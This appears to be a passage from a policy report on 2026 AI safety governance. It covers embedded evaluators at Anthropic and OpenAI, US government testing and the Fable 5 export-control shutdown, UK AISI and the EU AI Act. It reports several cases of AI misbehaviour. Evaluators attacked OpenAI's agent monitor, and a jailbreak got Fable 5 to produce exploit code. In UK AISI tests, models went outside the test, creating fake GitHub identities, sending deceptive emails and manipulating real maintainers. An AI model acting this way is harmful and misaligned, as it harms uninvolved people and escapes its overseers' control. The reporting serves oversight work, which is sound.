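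Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both pledges. BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, and xAI and Nvidia are not on the list either. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, and the US Treasury secretary attended, but none of the three countries is listed as a signatory. The call remains open to new signatories.

The Paris text is closer than the White House one to a programme for testing models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on an existing international network of measurement and evaluation bodies. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Developers promised to make it easier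 for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

They promised to strengthen early alerts and reports about serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and to study whether to create an international mechanism for them. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

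In ABC Color's fuller account of the shutdown pledge, developers promise to establish mechanisms for interrupting a system's operation. This is narrower than BetaKit's description of a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong. A company could install such a mechanism and never use it, and the accounts of the call give no condition that would require its use. As written, the Seoul promise not to deploy a model that was too risky went further.

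Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable and no sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Days before the signing, Canada's government had also announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies it would be holding to the call.

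### METR inside Anthropic

In his September essay on slowing down, Amodei called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so the teams could verify whether the companies were following their safety practices and commitments. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees this access.

The six METR evaluators at Anthropic have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture details could leak because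 the evaluators may work with other companies, though it will generally try to share those details when the issue justifies it. The six are also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms give METR more freedom than Anthropic at first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had become more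 open.

Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level of access, where evaluators will receive more information and can publish without approval.

METR's November report on how fast AI is accelerating research at Anthropic shows why the definition of those redaction categories matters. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, "We redacted a lot", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, in a statement reprinted in German in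 uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

McCandlish says that this project was separate from the embedded team, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. The newer terms limit redactions more tightly, so the report isn't a fair test of them. But Anthropic still regards information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive. METR needs this information to show how fast AI is progressing, so even a narrow category of permitted redactions could cover the most important evidence.

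### OpenAI's dispute over contact with METR

OpenAI had given outsiders unusual access during the summer, though on tight terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face breach. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

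From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose devices never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

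On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Less than a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not publicly specify what the three had done.

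The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and never put the reason in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers add that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

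Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details, as thezvi acknowledges, and its silence is consistent with both accounts. Either way, someone who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside evaluators has reason to be careful about what to tell the next ones, especially without knowing what was allowed. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise about embedded auditors. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

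### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
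| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No end date reported | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Findings, after redactions |
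| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not reported | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward OpenAI's models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring this out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will see unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

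But the access falls well short of an employee's. Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. None of the four can read Slack, where employees talk to one another. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

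METR can set its own priorities when assessing the training run, but only within that run. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Judging by the published terms, OpenAI hasn't kept that promise, although it could still do so after a first phase of pilots.

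### Who pays and who can end the work

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their models. In August it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, so losing one company's cooperation wouldn't bankrupt it. It would still lose access to that company's unreleased models, and METR acknowledged, in a disclosure that NPR quotes, that this creates an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with AI company staff.

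A stricter rule against personal ties would leave few qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people being assessed.

Money is a bigger problem with Anthropic's other prominent choice, the consulting firm Accenture. Under a partnership announced in September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will do the evaluating. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. Anthropic's own conditions for an evaluator include no financial or operational dependence on the company, and it's hard to see how Accenture meets them. Goodfire has a similar difficulty at OpenAI, since its main task is to help the company's researchers debug their models. thezvi compares this to contract work, but also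 notes a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't remove its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas the reported terms don't require Anthropic to keep METR. METR disclosed that any company in the cross-company exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

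### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether a company has named an evaluator under the White House Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have, and OpenAI cites its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI don't have to disclose whom they have hired. A company can also announce who sits on its board committee, but the public can't know what auditors told the committee or whether it acted unless someone publishes that.

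The Paris call could become easier to check if its signatories build the repository. Anyone could then see which companies had filed results and compare models in the same format, though how much they could see would depend on who decides which results are sensitive. Independent experts can already confirm whether a developer let them test a model. A shutdown mechanism is harder to verify, because outsiders would need to see it demonstrated on the systems the company uses. They would also struggle to tell whether a lack of early warnings meant that nothing had happened or that a problem had not been reported.

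Under Anthropic's arrangement, readers can see what METR publishes and whether it objects to the redactions, but they have to trust its reading of the hidden evidence. At OpenAI, readers can easily check in 2027 whether Apollo's two promised reports have appeared. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments because, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers this. METR can investigate that question at Anthropic, but it can't make the company fix what it finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluation needs to be backed by other tools, including a rule that makes companies correct deficiencies, but neither pledge contains such a rule.

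## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Like METR and Apollo, government testers in the United States and Britain rely on companies' consent to test frontier models, and they have no power to stop a release. The US government did force Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June 2026, days after a launch that government testers had helped to prepare, but it used export controls to do so.

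### The American centre and its agreements

The American testing body is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

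OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. It would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes the agreements as not legally binding, so a company could stop sharing its models without breaking the law.

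Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match new instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The 2024 agreements covered safety risks in general. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

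Developers often provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Classified testing should help evaluators assess weapons and hacking risks, for which the most realistic tests may depend on secret government information.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST counts tests done both before and after release and didn't give separate figures, so the total doesn't show how many models the centre examined early enough to affect a launch.

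CAISI can do little by itself about a bad test result beyond telling the developer, suggesting a fix and sharing its findings with other agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported in May that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could influence how and when new models came out.

### Two evaluations the centre published

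The centre used to publish some of its results. In December 2024, it and the British institute released a joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its launch. They compared o1 with four earlier models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For the cyber tests, the American team used 40 public challenges in which a model has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), and the best other model solved 14 (35%). o1 solved every challenge that any of the others did, plus three in cryptography that none of them did.

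A lead of four challenges out of 40 could be luck, and the institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The challenges were also public, so a model's training data might have included solutions. But readers could see what the testers had done and judge how much the result meant.

The centre doesn't always need an agreement to test a model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which the Chinese company had released with weights that anyone can download. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. AI agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

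CAISI could be blunt about DeepSeek because it didn't need the company's cooperation. Like private evaluators, it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, because it relies on their cooperation.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the national security agencies a much larger role in testing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the American signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

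The benchmark measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. The agencies set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached it, after consulting the head of CISA and several other officials. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

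Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is likely to be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to help strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

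This resembles the 30-day review in Hassabis's proposal, except that Hassabis counted back from a model's release, while the order counts back from when trusted partners receive it, which could be well before the public does. Neither the proposal nor the order sets a minimum length for the review.

A developer can't refuse the designation, even though it can refuse to hand over its model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this point in a post on X quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objecting that the NSA makes the decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest." It's unclear how the NSA would test a closed model before release if the developer refused access. The order attaches no penalty to designation, but a company might hesitate to launch a product that the NSA had secretly classed as a powerful hacking tool.

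The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, though involving them would take time and resources.

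Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, so officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a power it has under another law against Anthropic.

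### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

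According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

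If Anthropic's test is right, the shutdown did little to stop attackers, who could have used a model that was already available. But Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. The government's evidence is harder to judge, because the letter gave no details and Anthropic says officials described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

CAISSI's part in the decision is also unclear. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISSI, another part of the department. But Anthropic says that CAISSI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily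 strong".

Both statements could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell what CAISSI found before the letter went out. Kessler's answer suggests that a bad result from CAISSI can have serious consequences if BIS acts on it, even though CAISSI has no power to stop a release.

### The legal power behind the letter

BIS acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations allow BIS to send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said it also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. BIS had used such letters to block sales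 of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The regulations may not extend that far. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that in 2016 it said potential access to technology is not a release. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter itself applied to foreigners from all countries.

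The government could argue that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary cloud software does. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this. The argument would probably fail, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished software, too, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that software as this kind of export.

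Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing rules covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

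### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

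The government wanted commitments from Anthropic as well as a technical fix. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

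Anthropic published its own commitments, promising to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help them. It also committed to warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for joint research. Anthropic had already been doing some of this for nearly two years, but it made the new promises while its most important product was off the market, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary.

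Anthropic's cooperation with government testers did not prevent the US government from restricting Fable 5 three days after its release. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

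It makes sense for a government to be able to act after a launch, because people keep finding flaws that testers missed. Anthropic accepts this, but wants the government to act under a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In June there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the proposal.

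### What refusing might cost

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under similar pressure from the administration. OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default" but was the best way to get the model to more people.

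At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the June order. The order calls the programme voluntary, but Kessler was describing a threat against companies that don't follow it. TechCentral reported that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned after the shutdown that export controls were now "a standing policy tool" for use against any inconvenient lab.

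Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration intervenes case by case without clear rules. This gives companies a strong reason to take part in government testing, but no guidance on how to pass. It also leaves room for favouritism. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against the company. This doesn't prove that the government was punishing Anthropic, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

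### The framework that stayed private

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their early-August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff presented the final version to invited companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia.

The administration decided not to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmark but not for the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

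Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from anonymous accounts. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the White House meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials from several offices will carry out the reviews. They asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. Testing near-final models makes the results more relevant to what people will use, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems.

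The models must stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models." Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which most testing rules do not cover. But the word could also refer to government employees, and people outside the process cannot check the wording.

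The framework excludes open models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. Nolan points out that this omits the Chinese models that most worry US officials, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. CAISSI can still download and test such models, as it did with DeepSeek's, but only after release.

Some people told Nolan that an exemption from review could help smaller American labs catch up with the leaders. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. They also had no say in the rules, while their largest competitors had commented on a draft.

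Secrecy may keep companies out of the programme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for reviews they knew too little about. The law firm Ropes & Gray had noted in its analysis of the order that developers may not know in advance whether their models will be covered, because the benchmark is classified. Foreign developers may also be reluctant to hand their models to an American intelligence agency.

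Adam Thierer of R Street, who generally opposes AI regulation, called the programme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, likewise argues that it is voluntary in name only. "Licensing" slightly overstates it, since no company is known to need the NSA's permission to release a model. But after June, a company planning to skip the review had to consider what BIS might do.

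The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't name the companies taking part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) examined what the framework left unclear. A bill introduced in November would make NSA reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

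### CAISSI in November 2026

CAISI became less visible as the NSA's role grew. Days after Trump signed the June order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). Senator Ted Budd raised the same reports in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

CAISI was struggling by the autumn. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, reported a budget of $10 million a year, about a seventh of what METR had raised in commitments. The administration had fired the centre's director in April after only days in the job, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was serving as acting director alongside his main job.

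Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to suit technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but while CAISI keeps its evaluations private, outsiders cannot check whether the White House is interfering with them.

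CAISSI still publishes some material. In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for dealing with AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. The guidance is useful and draws on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models, but it doesn't include results for any particular model.

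Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked AP what government testers are for if the largest companies are also hiring their own evaluators. Representative Josh Gottheimer said at an event in November that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good reason to have government testers, though CAISSI, with $10 million a year, may also lack the capacity.

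### Britain's AI Security Institute

AP reports that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that UK AISI gets around $80 million a year. Britain has far fewer frontier developers than the United States, so most of the important models UK AISI tests come from American companies.

| | CAISSI | Framework under Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | By agreement | By agreement, for up to 30 days | By agreement |
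| Main dangers tested | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | Not public | About $80 million |
| Publishes results for named models | Reportedly told to stop in June 2026 | No, the benchmark is classified | Yes, for some models |
| Can block a release | No | No | No |

Companies sometimes give UK AISI far more than access to the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company let both governments' testers see the scores its classifiers assigned to their attacks. Testers could see how close an attack had come to succeeding and adjust the next one, while an ordinary user would see only a refusal. Anthropic was in touch with the testers every day at critical stages.

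The institute also gives other parts of the British government access to new models. *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI.

UK AISI has continued to publish findings, including awkward ones, about named models. In July 2026 it ran cyber tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key safety classifiers switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software projects.

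UK AISI said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. One bad run could account for many of them, so these numbers don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely to misbehave. Testers had also removed protections that ordinary users would encounter. The result is still worrying because the models were supposed to attack a test environment but went after real targets instead, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand.

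The episode also reflects badly on UK AISI's precautions. The institute had given powerful models an open internet connection without enough monitoring to catch them quickly, and it is now adding network controls and real-time monitoring. Publishing an account of the episode was embarrassing, but other testers can learn from it. CAISI could have made similar mistakes since June without the public hearing about them.

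UK AISI has no more power over a release than CAISI does. It isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer, advise ministers and perhaps publish its findings, but the developer decides whether to release the model. Britain also has fewer options if persuasion fails, because the companies and most of their computers are in the United States.

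For the same reason, UK AISI's access depends partly on the US government. The June order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, so British testers who had worked on its safeguards presumably lost access along with everyone else. The August framework could create a more lasting problem. Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner", and the British government did not respond to its questions. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments at all.

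## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

American and British government testers need a developer's consent, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks they find. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office a year later. The developer runs the tests and can release the model without outside approval, but the Commission can intervene if it suspects a breach or a serious danger.

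### Which models carry "systemic risk"

The Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

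The testing duties cover only models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion calculations (Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the law as amended in July 2026). The same article lets the Commission designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers.

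A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building a model with systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify the label.

The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may already be too low. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who drafted the EU's safety rules for these models said they had 5 to 15 companies in mind. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or add measures of capability. The Commission has the power to do this, but the threshold in the law hasn't changed.

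The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold could also miss dangerous models. Anthropic disclosed that many of its 2026 models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that a very capable model could fall below 10²⁵ as training becomes more efficient. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't remove the testing duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules unless they carry systemic risk.

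The Act is harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. The legal definition, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market. But developers of models with systemic risk must also address risks from development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run. Developers therefore can't wait until launch to start assessing a model they plan to sell. It is less clear what they must do for a model they never intend to release.

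### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 sets out four duties for developers of these models:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and the developer must document the results.
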